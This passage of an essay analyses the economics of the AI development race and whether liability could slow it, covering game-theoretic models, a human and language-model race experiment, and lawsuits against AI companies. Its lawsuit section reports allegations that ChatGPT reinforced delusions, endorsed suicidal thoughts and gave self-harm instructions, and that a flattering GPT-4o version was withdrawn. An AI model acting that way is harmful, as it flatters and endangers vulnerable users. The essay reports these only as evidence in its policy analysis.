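The shared loss cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. His comparison with nuclear weapons shows why this assumption matters. He argues that a country that doesn't strike first in a nuclear standoff survives, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to start one. In *Nuclear fallacy*, a version for general readers published by the Lowy Institute, he writes that mutual destruction is no longer a deterrent in the AGI race.

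But with the example's numbers, Tan's formula for the nuclear standoff gives a threshold of $122.2 billion, the same as the privately worthwhile threshold for AGI. The formulas differ only in what happens to a player that waits. Tan assumes that the other side won't attack in the nuclear standoff but will deploy in the AGI race.

This is what a player can expect if a safe AGI is worth $50 billion:

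| | If the rival would deploy | If the rival would also hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Go first | Lose $65 billion | Lose $65 billion |
| Hold back | Lose $100 billion | Lose nothing |

Throughout the suicide region, a player that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because deploying there loses money. Two players who trusted each other could therefore both hold back, and neither would have a reason to deploy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also find that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger is high enough.

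Even a little doubt that the rival will go ahead raises the preemptive threshold. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back for good, a player that waits expects to lose $90 billion instead of $100 billion, and the threshold doubles to $22.2 billion. At a 50 percent chance, it is $66.7 billion.

A delay would also help. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy, but only after another year of safety research has halved the risk of disaster. A player that lets its rival go first then expects to lose $50 billion, so it again deploys today only if V exceeds $66.7 billion.

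In the suicide region, a voluntary pause could work without changing the payoffs, because each player needs only enough assurance that the other will hold back. Hassabis and Amodei sounded like players in that position at Davos, when they made slowing down conditional on others doing the same. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That argument holds above $122.2 billion, but not in the suicide region. Above that amount, a player would profit from deploying even if its rival held back, so trust alone would not stop it.

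Tan accepts that players might wait if they could monitor each other. A leader that knew its rival was years from deploying could ignore the threat of preemption and wait until deployment was privately worthwhile. But he warns that a player that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

### Would small disasters slow the race?

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, though some people hope that such a "warning shot" would frighten developers into cooperating. His examples are a trading system that crashes financial markets and a system that cuts off power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid. A warning shot might convince both players that a full disaster would cost $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, but the preemptive threshold would stay at $11.1 billion. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival would even have more reason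 to go first after a warning.

Tan's argument covers only what people learn about the size of the disaster. A small disaster could also teach them that their systems are less safe than they thought. If both players cut their estimate of the chance of safe deployment from 90 to 50 percent, the preemptive threshold rises from $11.1 billion to $20 billion, because a player that goes first is less likely to end up with a working AGI. That is still a small change. If the leader would also have to pay $100 billion in damages for an unsafe system, the same bad news would raise the threshold much more, from $22.2 billion to $120 billion.

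A warning can also change what players expect of each other. The Hugging Face break-in may have done this by helping to prompt the calls for a slowdown. If those calls persuaded each company that there was even a 10 percent chance the others would hold back, they would have as much effect in Tan's model as $100 billion of liability.

Tan's argument does not count against punitive damages for near misses, because only the company responsible would pay them. He himself says a warning shot could work if it led governments to impose liability or make the winner share its gains.

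### Going first and being careful are different choices

In Tan's model, a player that holds back gives up the whole prize. Most safety decisions require giving up much less. For example, a developer may have to decide whether to run another month of tests, knowing that the delay will make it slightly more likely to lose.

Suppose two developers each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and each system has a 10 percent chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. One developer can run a test that halves the risk from its own system but lowers its chance of winning to 49 percent. The test reduces its expected loss from a disaster, whoever causes it, from $100 billion to $75.5 billion. It also raises the developer's chance of winning with a safe AGI from 45 percent to about 46.6 percent. The developer should therefore run the test however large the prize is, even if nobody could ever sue the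 developer.

A disaster that would hit every company may not stop a developer from racing. In Tan's comparison, the risk is the same whoever goes first, so the developer can't reduce it by letting a rival go first. The shared disaster can still make the developer more careful while it races, because the care it takes changes how likely the disaster is.

The prospect of a shared disaster restrains the developer only if it thinks the risk is high. If each system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster, the same test would reduce the developer's expected disaster loss by only about $25 million but, with a $1 trillion prize, would cost it about $10 billion in expected winnings. The developer would skip the test, even though people outside the race might gain a great deal from it.

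A developer doesn't count the harm to its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each count only a third of the danger their own speed adds. The shared loss still restrains each company, but less than if it counted the full danger. In an illustrative calibration, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent if each company has to count all the danger it adds, which is roughly what liability is meant to achieve.

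### How much liability would it take?

Unlike the shared loss, damages fall on the leader alone. If the leader must pay P when its system turns out to be unsafe, the preemptive threshold in a winner-take-all race becomes

(I + (1 − π)P)/π

and every extra dollar of P raises it. With a liability of $100 billion, the leader expects to pay $10 billion, and the threshold rises from $11.1 billion to $22.2 billion. That is far below the $233.3 billion at which deployment would be socially worthwhile. To reach that figure, the liability would have to be $2 trillion, or twice what the disaster would cost each player.

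Tan calls this the "double liability rule". It makes the leader pay for its rival's loss and its own, with no penalty on top of the harm. The leader would otherwise ignore its own loss because it expects to suffer it in any case. If the leader could trust its rival to hold back, it would already count its own loss, and half as much liability, $1 trillion, would be enough.

The rule also counts only the two players' losses. This might be tolerable if the players are the United States and China, but it makes little sense for two companies, since almost all the victims of a global disaster would be outsiders. If outsiders stood to lose $10 trillion in the example, the liability would have to be $12 trillion to cover everyone's losses. The model also leaves out outsiders' gains from a safe AGI, which are a reason to allow deployment sooner.

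Tan's equations also don't match his text. In the text, a developer that deploys without a safety certificate forfeits the money it has posted whether or not anything goes wrong, but in the equations it forfeits the money only if the system is unsafe. The difference is large because a system in the example has only a 10 percent chance of being unsafe.

| Amount at stake | Threshold if the leader pays only when the system is unsafe | Threshold if the leader is certain to pay |
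|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $16.7 billion | $66.7 billion |
| $100 billion | $22.2 billion | $122.2 billion |
| $200 billion | $33.3 billion | $233.3 billion |
| $300 billion | $44.4 billion | $344.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $122.2 billion | $1.12 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $233.3 billion | $2.23 trillion |

A certain forfeit of $200 billion would deter a developer as much as a 10 percent chance of a $2 trillion liability. Nobody has to collect the forfeit after a catastrophe, and overconfidence doesn't make it look smaller. A developer that puts its chance of failure at 1 percent instead of 10 percent expects to pay only $20 billion of a $2 trillion liability, but it would still lose all of a $200 billion forfeit. However, the forfeit depends on the certificate being reliable, because a developer that obtains one for an unsafe system pays nothing.

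Tan's remark that a leader might rationally forfeit its money to gain dominance is true for some amounts but not others. If AGI is worth $50 billion, going first is $25 billion better than going second with a $100 billion liability, but $165 billion worse with a $2 trillion liability. A larger prize needs a larger liability to offset it, but a large enough liability can offset any finite prize. If AGI were worth $1 trillion, it would take a liability of $8.9 trillion to hold a player back. By Tan's own social benchmark, though, nobody should want to hold it back, because the two players together would expect to come out ahead.

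That benchmark is too favorable to deployment if part of the prize is power over the loser. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but in his equations a follower whose rival builds a safe AGI merely gains nothing. Suppose being dominated would cost the follower $100 billion. Each player would then go first even if its own AGI were worthless and it faced a $100 billion liability. The liability needed to match the social benchmark would rise from $2 trillion to $3.8 trillion, so fear of a rival's victory raises the required liability, just as a larger prize does.

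In this model, liability could slow the race even if, as many people worry, courts could reach only some of the companies. Suppose an American developer faces a $100 billion liability and a foreign rival faces none. The American developer will not deploy first until V reaches $22.2 billion. If the rival knows this, it has no reason to fear preemption before then and can wait until just before that point. A $2 trillion liability on the American developer alone would let the rival wait until deployment was privately worthwhile, when V reaches $122.2 billion. But the rival would then win the race, so the American government might not keep the law in force for long.

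Tan admits that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin. He argues that a smaller liability would still help, and that the mechanism best suits severe but survivable failures, since their cost is at least finite. Under the formula, a developer with $300 billion that a court could take would wait until V reached $44.4 billion, four times the threshold without liability. So collectible liability deters even in a winner-take-all race where the fear of a shared disaster does nothing. But $300 billion is only 15 percent of the $2 trillion the example requires, and if the disaster would cost each player $100 trillion, courts would need to collect $200 trillion.

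## What do other race models and experiments say about penalties and speed?

In Tan's model, a company that holds back lets its rival go first, so fear of a shared disaster restrains nobody and any restraint has to come from liability. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead assume in their two 2026 papers that companies can watch each other and respond. In their models, a dangerous enough race can stop without any penalty.

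### Stopping if the rival stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that improve their AI until they decide to stop for good. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Progress by the leading company risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

A company deciding whether to continue compares how fast progress raises its future profits with the risk of losing them all. If progress raises those profits by 20 percent a year and the risk is 10 percent a year, it should continue. Once the risk exceeds 20 percent, each company would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too, so they only have to coordinate.

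Coordination is easy if each company sees immediately when the other stops. Once each would prefer to stop if the other did, a company can stop knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. So in every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither company could gain by changing its plan alone), both have stopped by that point.

Slow news of a stop makes this harder. In the paper's main numerical example, a company's progress raises its profits at 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent, and racing carries a danger of 100 percent a year. These are continuous rates, so the chance of disaster within a year is about 63 percent. The paper leaves the unit of time open, and years are only an illustration. Two companies, each sure that the other is rational, might race forever only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

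Distrust does more damage. Suppose news takes two years to arrive on average, and each company fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If each thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 percent, they race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17 percent, stopping first can be worthwhile. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational companies would race forever is at most about 4 percent.

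Because the danger in this example is so high, companies need little trust to avoid racing to ruin. If the danger were 60 percent a year instead of 100, they would need trust of at least about 38 percent.

Faster news about a rival can also make companies less likely to stop. A company that expects to hear quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it hears, and if both do this, neither stops. When trust is about 8 percent, the companies can still stop together if the news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes less than about seven months, one of them will find it worthwhile to stop first. If the delay is between those two lengths, they race until disaster.

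These results change if models that companies have already built stay dangerous after development stops. Suppose a company discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, and another year of progress would permanently add three percentage points to the annual danger. If the existing danger is 5 percent a year, the company continues developing only if progress raises its profits by more than 20 percent, or 3 / (10 + 5). If the existing danger is 50 percent, the threshold falls to 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Liability could have a similar effect on a company that already expects ruinous lawsuits over its earlier systems, because it has little left to lose by releasing the next one.

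### Pacing instead of stopping

Companies can also slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a safety threshold, the level of AI that safety research can currently handle. The threshold rises at a speed g, which is less than 1, the fastest speed at which a company can develop. Companies that pace stay at the threshold and run no risk, while companies that race move past it and risk a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

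Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is the same however far AI is past the threshold, the outcome depends on how the danger compares with two numbers:

Lower cutoff: (1 − g)(α − β)

Upper cutoff: (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each company gives up when both pace. If the danger is below it, both companies find racing worth the risk, and pacing can't last. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is above that, a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so permanent racing isn't an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are possible. Both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

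The cutoffs also suggest what happens when a race gets closer to winner-take-all. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. In a mild race, a company's own progress raises its profits at 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 15 percent. In a fierce race, the rates are 100 and 98 percent, so most of what one company gains comes from the other.

| | Mild race | Fierce race |
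|---|---|---|
| Pacing can't last if the danger is below | 2.5 percent a year | 1 percent a year |
| Permanent racing can't last if the danger is above | 10 percent a year | 50 percent a year |
| Longest secrecy that pacing survives if the danger is 5 percent a year | 4.7 years | 9 months |

Pacing is still possible in a fiercer race. It can even work when the danger is lower, because the companies gain so little if they all race. But racing can also persist when the danger is much higher, so more depends on what the companies expect of each other.

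The last row of the table shows how long a company could keep a new model secret without making cheating worthwhile, assuming a discount rate of 10 percent a year. A company that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and that lead is worth much more in the fierce race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, the first step of Amodei's plan, could shorten the period of secrecy.

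Pacing also has to begin early enough. If AI is already far past the safety threshold, the leader would have to wait so long for safety research to catch up that it would rather keep racing. The model also assumes that there are only two companies and that everyone knows how high the danger is. If the leader instead thinks the danger is 1 percent a year, it will race even if the true figure is 20 percent.

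### Where liability comes in

Neither paper models liability. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that a company cares only about its own lost profits, but Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that companies could sustain pacing more easily if they bore any of society's losses, as they would under liability.

Their model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose a disaster would cost a company its future profits plus damages of equal value. The company would then treat a danger of 5 percent a year as if it were 10 percent. In the mild race, 10 percent reaches the upper cutoff, so slightly larger damages would make permanent racing unstable. In the fierce race, 10 percent is still far below the upper cutoff of 50 percent, but pacing could survive up to about 19 months of secrecy instead of 9. Even damages too small to end a race could therefore make an agreement to slow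 down more likely to last.

Liability deters a company only if it can pay. In this model, the disaster has already ended the company's profits, so liability would not further deter a start-up with no other business.

Liability for smaller accidents avoids this problem. A judgment that bankrupts a company ends its profits, as the disaster would. If racing carried a 5 percent annual chance of disaster and another 5 percent chance of such a judgment, the company would count a roughly 10 percent annual chance of losing its future profits.

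These models therefore weaken the claim that damages must exceed the whole prize to make any difference. When the danger is between the cutoffs, liability only has to help companies trust that their rivals will pace. When the danger is below the lower cutoff, companies prefer to race, so liability has to change that preference.

### The prize and the neglected danger

In the economist Li Gan's model, companies go too fast for two reasons. Each company neglects the danger that its speed adds for its rivals, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

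In the model, the three companies progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each puts half of its computing power into research, and this progress takes 18 months. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint value, research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power and the same progress takes 69 months.

Liability acts on the neglected danger, as in the second row of the table below, but a company that arrives early without causing harm still has a better chance at the prize. The columns differ in how likely a catastrophe is at full speed, and Gan's formulas give these results:

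| | If the danger at full speed is 75 percent | If it is 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months, 75 percent risk | 18 months, 25 percent risk |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 37 months, 33 percent risk | 37 months, 8 percent risk |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 55 months, 12 percent risk | 33 months, 10 percent risk |
| Common rule | 69 months, 6 percent risk | 48 months, 4 percent risk |

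The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause we remove first. At the higher danger, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the neglected danger first leaves 39 percent of the gap, which is then the contest's share. The average of the two is 65 percent. At the lower danger, the contest's share is 69 percent if we remove it first, 20 percent if we remove it second, and 44 percent on average.

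The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its chance of winning as a company that counts all of it. Gan expresses this as a hurdle, which is how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts the delay. At the higher danger, the hurdle is 8.3 percent for a racing company, 2.75 percent for one that counts all the danger it adds, and 0.25 percent under the common rule.

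So liability could roughly double the time the race takes without ending it. That would remove 61 percent of the excess risk at the higher danger and 80 percent at the lower one, but it would still leave a 33 percent chance of catastrophe in the more dangerous case. For liability alone to slow companies to the common rule's pace, a catastrophe would have to cost the company responsible about 7 times what it has at stake in the less dangerous case and roughly 33 times in the more dangerous one, which is more than any company could pay.

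Gan counts only the companies' own losses. Liability for harm to everybody else would slow them further, as long as they could pay it.

The prize in this model is far from winner-take-all. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins it 55 percent of the time. If a head start mattered twice as much, the companies would finish in under 15 months with an 81 percent risk. If it mattered half as much, they would take 29 months and the risk would be 49 percent.

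Gan's numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has measured them. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the prize's share of the industry's value, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to put half of their computing power into research. The contest therefore explains whatever speed the other causes don't, partly because Gan chose its strength to produce that result. If the danger at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest of this kind makes companies race that fast.

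Penalties that make companies spend more on safety may also lead them to speed up their research. If every company raises its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing companies raise research from 50 to 75 percent, because going a month faster is now less dangerous. The risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would be 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety work. A negligence rule that required more safety work without limiting speed could have the same effect.

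Liability that reached only one of the three companies would reduce the risk less than a common rule would. If one company slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

### People in a simulated race

All of these models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a technological race where speed brings a risk of losing everything. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company. The main analysis covers 338 people.

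In each round, both players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. An unsafe move also earned more points in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. If the maximum was 60 percent and half of the winner's moves were unsafe, the chance of a setback was 30 percent. Tied players each faced this risk too, but a player who lost the race did not.

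About 56 percent of moves were unsafe both in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and in the group with a maximum of 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at the higher risk. The players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their moves either.

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent should have mattered a great deal. In a race of average length, it lowers the expected score of two players who always play unsafe from 27 points each to 7, while two who always play safe can expect 59 each. The study was too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but it is evidence against a large effect.

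After seeing these results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which 64 percent of moves were unsafe. A simple comparison shows a significant difference from both of the other groups. But the researchers collected these data later, and 69 percent of the new group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the others. The difference is no longer significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality and for people playing in pairs. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a substantial penalty works better than a small one.

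The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's last move; the odds roughly doubled if the rival had just played unsafe. This finding is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it after their planned tests had failed. It falls just short of significance in the type of analysis they had planned. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the paper's title emphasizes, but this result is significant in only one version of the main analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that neither finding shows what caused the players' choices.

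If people do copy their rivals' unsafe moves, a penalty could reduce those moves by more than its direct effect, because making one player more careful would also make the other more careful. The experiment doesn't test this, since both players in a pair always faced the same maximum risk.

### How much the setback resembles damages

The setback is like a court award that bankrupts a company, because it depends on the player's own conduct and takes everything the player has but no more. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent is like making courts more likely to hold a reckless company liable, without changing how much they can collect. The experiment also includes a prize for finishing first, which the field studies of oil drillers and chemical plants lacked.

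Real liability would also apply to companies that lose the race. In the experiment, only the winner can be penalized, which can make winning unattractive without making anyone safe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player always plays unsafe. The other starts with a safe move and then copies its rival, so it stays half a step behind. Over nine rounds, the winner earns 118.4 points but keeps them only a tenth of the time, for an average of 11.8. The player in second place does better, earning 16.6 points after making eight unsafe moves out of nine.

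The players also saw their exact risk on the screen in every round, and nobody had to prove anything in court. A developer has to guess both the chance of an accident and the chance of paying for it, so it could respond even less to a larger penalty. But executives have advisers, more time and far more than £2 at stake. No group played without a setback risk, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people act with a penalty than without one.

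Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models as players. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. These results are exploratory, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. In the researchers' tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from another family, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game differently, so a model's moves may reflect the wording of the game more than the size of the penalty.

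## Have lawsuits and legal exposure changed what AI companies do?

AI companies have paid to settle lawsuits, redesigned products that people sued over, looked for insurance and lobbied for protection from damages. Liability therefore still matters to them, despite the prize they expect from winning the AI race.

That refutes the crudest form of the argument, but not the form based on the time that care takes. A company willing to spend billions of dollars on settlements might still refuse to delay a model by a month. So for each response, we need to know whether the company gave up money or progress in the race.

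### The authors' case against Anthropic

The largest payment so far was over copyright, not safety. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a library for training its models. Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use covered training on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but not its library of pirated copies.

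Alsup's ruling quotes Amodei as wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting the books legally. At $20 each, seven million books would have cost about $140 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic eventually paid. Pirating them made sense only if the time saved was extremely valuable, or if nobody at the start-up, which had no revenue, expected to pay for the piracy.

According to the ruling, Anthropic later became less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024 it began buying and scanning printed books in bulk. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta by then, but nobody had yet sued Anthropic over the books. The threat of liability therefore seems to have changed where the company got its data, but only after it had used the faster method of pirating books.

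American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages, which fall within a range set by law, without proving any loss. In this case the range was $200 to $150,000 per work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). In July 2025 Judge Alsup allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded. Anthropic asked an appeals court to intervene, arguing that it faced hundreds of billions of dollars in potential damages at a trial only months away, and that this would force it to settle whether or not it was in the right.

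Anthropic put the number of possible claimants at up to seven million, which at $150,000 each would come to $1.05 trillion. The final list had 482,460 works. The theoretical maximum for that list was about $72 billion, while the usual minimum of $750 per work would have come to $362 million.

The two sides signed a term sheet in August 2025, before the appeals court decided whether to hear the case. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, which is 2 percent of the theoretical maximum. On September 2, three days before the terms became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion.

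The court gave final approval to the Anthropic settlement on July 20, 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals followed. According to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*, Anthropic is paying in four installments, the last due in September 2027.

### Why a company in a race would settle

By settling, Anthropic avoided a trial that could have bankrupted it. If a ruinous award would have cost its owners the company's entire $183 billion value, paying $1.5 billion to avoid it was worthwhile as long as the chance of such an award was more than about 0.8 percent. The real threshold is somewhat higher, though still low, because a judge might have cut the award and a bankrupt Anthropic might have kept operating under its creditors.

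In this case, the large prize made liability more effective. The trial was due in December 2025, in the middle of the race, and a company that expects to win trillions has a lot to lose if a court bankrupts it first. A company with poor prospects would have had less to lose and might have gone to trial.

However, the settlement barely delayed Anthropic, although the sum was large for the company at the time. An AI-written summary of Anthropic's accounts in *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) puts its revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, so the settlement came to about a third of its 2025 revenue. (The larger figures Amodei gave at Davos were probably annual rates based on recent sales.) But the new funding was more than eight times the settlement, and Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that same month.

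Copyright law is also unusually favorable to plaintiffs. The authors could identify the copied books from lists of files, and the law provided for damages on each one. Victims of an unsafe AI system would have to prove that the system caused their injury and, in most cases, that the developer was careless. The settlement also left the legal questions unresolved for other companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes.

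### Suits over harm to chatbot users

Most safety lawsuits involve chatbots and vulnerable people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In a motion reproduced in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the Constitution protected its chatbot's output as speech and that product liability law did not apply to a service.

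In May 2025, the judge let claims proceed that the chatbot was badly designed and lacked warnings, but did not decide whether it was a product. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, announced settlements with her and several other families in January 2026 without disclosing the terms.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other families followed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court brought twelve such cases together in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

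The group had 33 cases by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict product liability claims and have to rely on theories such as negligence, which are harder to prove.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August.

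In one suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Like the victims of the shooting, most victims of a large AI accident or attack would not have been using the AI themselves, so a ruling for OpenAI on this point could weaken liability well beyond chatbots.

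### Did the lawsuits change the products?

Both companies changed their products while these cases were going on, but they were under pressure from several directions at once.

| Change | Litigation at the time | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, April 2025 | No suit against OpenAI over a user's suicide | Complaints from users |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine suit, filed a month earlier | News coverage, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
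| Character.AI stops open-ended chats for users under 18, November 2025 | Suits by several families | News reports, questions from regulators and a bill in the Senate |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Twelve suits, which the court grouped that month | Most users had moved to newer models |

OpenAI's parental controls are the best evidence that litigation mattered. On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and released them on September 29. The promise came before the Federal Trade Commission's September 11 order requiring OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to explain how they protected children.

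Publicity is harder to separate from the lawsuit because the lawsuit generated much of it. The complaint quoted Raine's conversations with ChatGPT at length, and newspapers reported them. Even if OpenAI was worried only about its reputation, the lawsuit was part of the reason.

Regulators probably influenced Character.AI's decision more than lawsuits did. The company attributed the decision to news reports and regulators' questions, although it had been facing lawsuits for a year. It had responded to Garcia's suit in 2024 with milder measures, such as pop-up messages directing users to a suicide hotline. The later ban was a bigger sacrifice, but the chief executive said users under 18 made up less than a tenth of the total.

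The timing of GPT-4o's removal is consistent with a response to the litigation. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* identifies GPT-4o as the model at issue in the coordinated cases. OpenAI said it removed the model because hardly anyone still chose it. That doesn't rule out a legal motive, since a company facing lawsuits over a product has reason not to mention them. But OpenAI would eventually have retired an old model anyway.

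Liability may also influence companies well before a verdict. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that a defendant who eventually wins can still have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. This gives companies a reason to test more carefully, but also to write less down.

These changes all made products safer for some users, but none required a company to stop training a more capable model. OpenAI, for example, could build parental controls without interrupting its research.

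### Insurance and investors' money

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, which suggests the company thought it might have to pay damages. One of the newspaper's sources put the sum much lower, and even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic paid the authors. The newspaper also reported that both companies were considering using investors' money to pay large claims, because insurers would not cover them in full. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

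Other insurers were moving away from covering AI at all. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, offered insurers similar exclusions from January 2026. Regulators have since approved most such requests, according to the report that CSIS cites. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single fault that caused thousands of losses at once.

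Insurance can make a company more careful if the insurer inspects its work and charges more for risky behavior. When a company pays legal claims with investors' money instead, only the investors can apply that pressure, and so far they have shown little sign of wanting to. Anthropic, for example, raised $13 billion after a judge had ruled against it over pirated books.

A legal threat that could ruin a start-up shrinks quickly if the company grows as fast as Anthropic has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion in October 2026. By then, fourteen months after agreeing to settle, the company could have paid the theoretical maximum of $72 billion in cash.

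### What Anthropic told its investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe what could go wrong. In a filing published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

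EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) describes two further warnings. A severe incident could expose Anthropic to legal claims, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. Anthropic might also delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if tests showed that the model needed more work, which could hurt the company's competitive position.

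In the second warning, a company itself states the premise that being careful means losing ground to rivals. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, reads the rest of the filing similarly. By his account, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also says that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

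Anthropic also warned that an accident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's own business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Such a backlash, like a shared disaster, restrains a company less than having to pay damages.

These warnings are limited evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Lawyers put every plausible danger into such a filing because shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out. Anthropic used 93 pages for its risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. This is an effect of liability, but on a company's disclosures rather than its products. Warning investors about a catastrophe is easy and doesn't make the catastrophe less likely.

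### What companies ask lawmakers for

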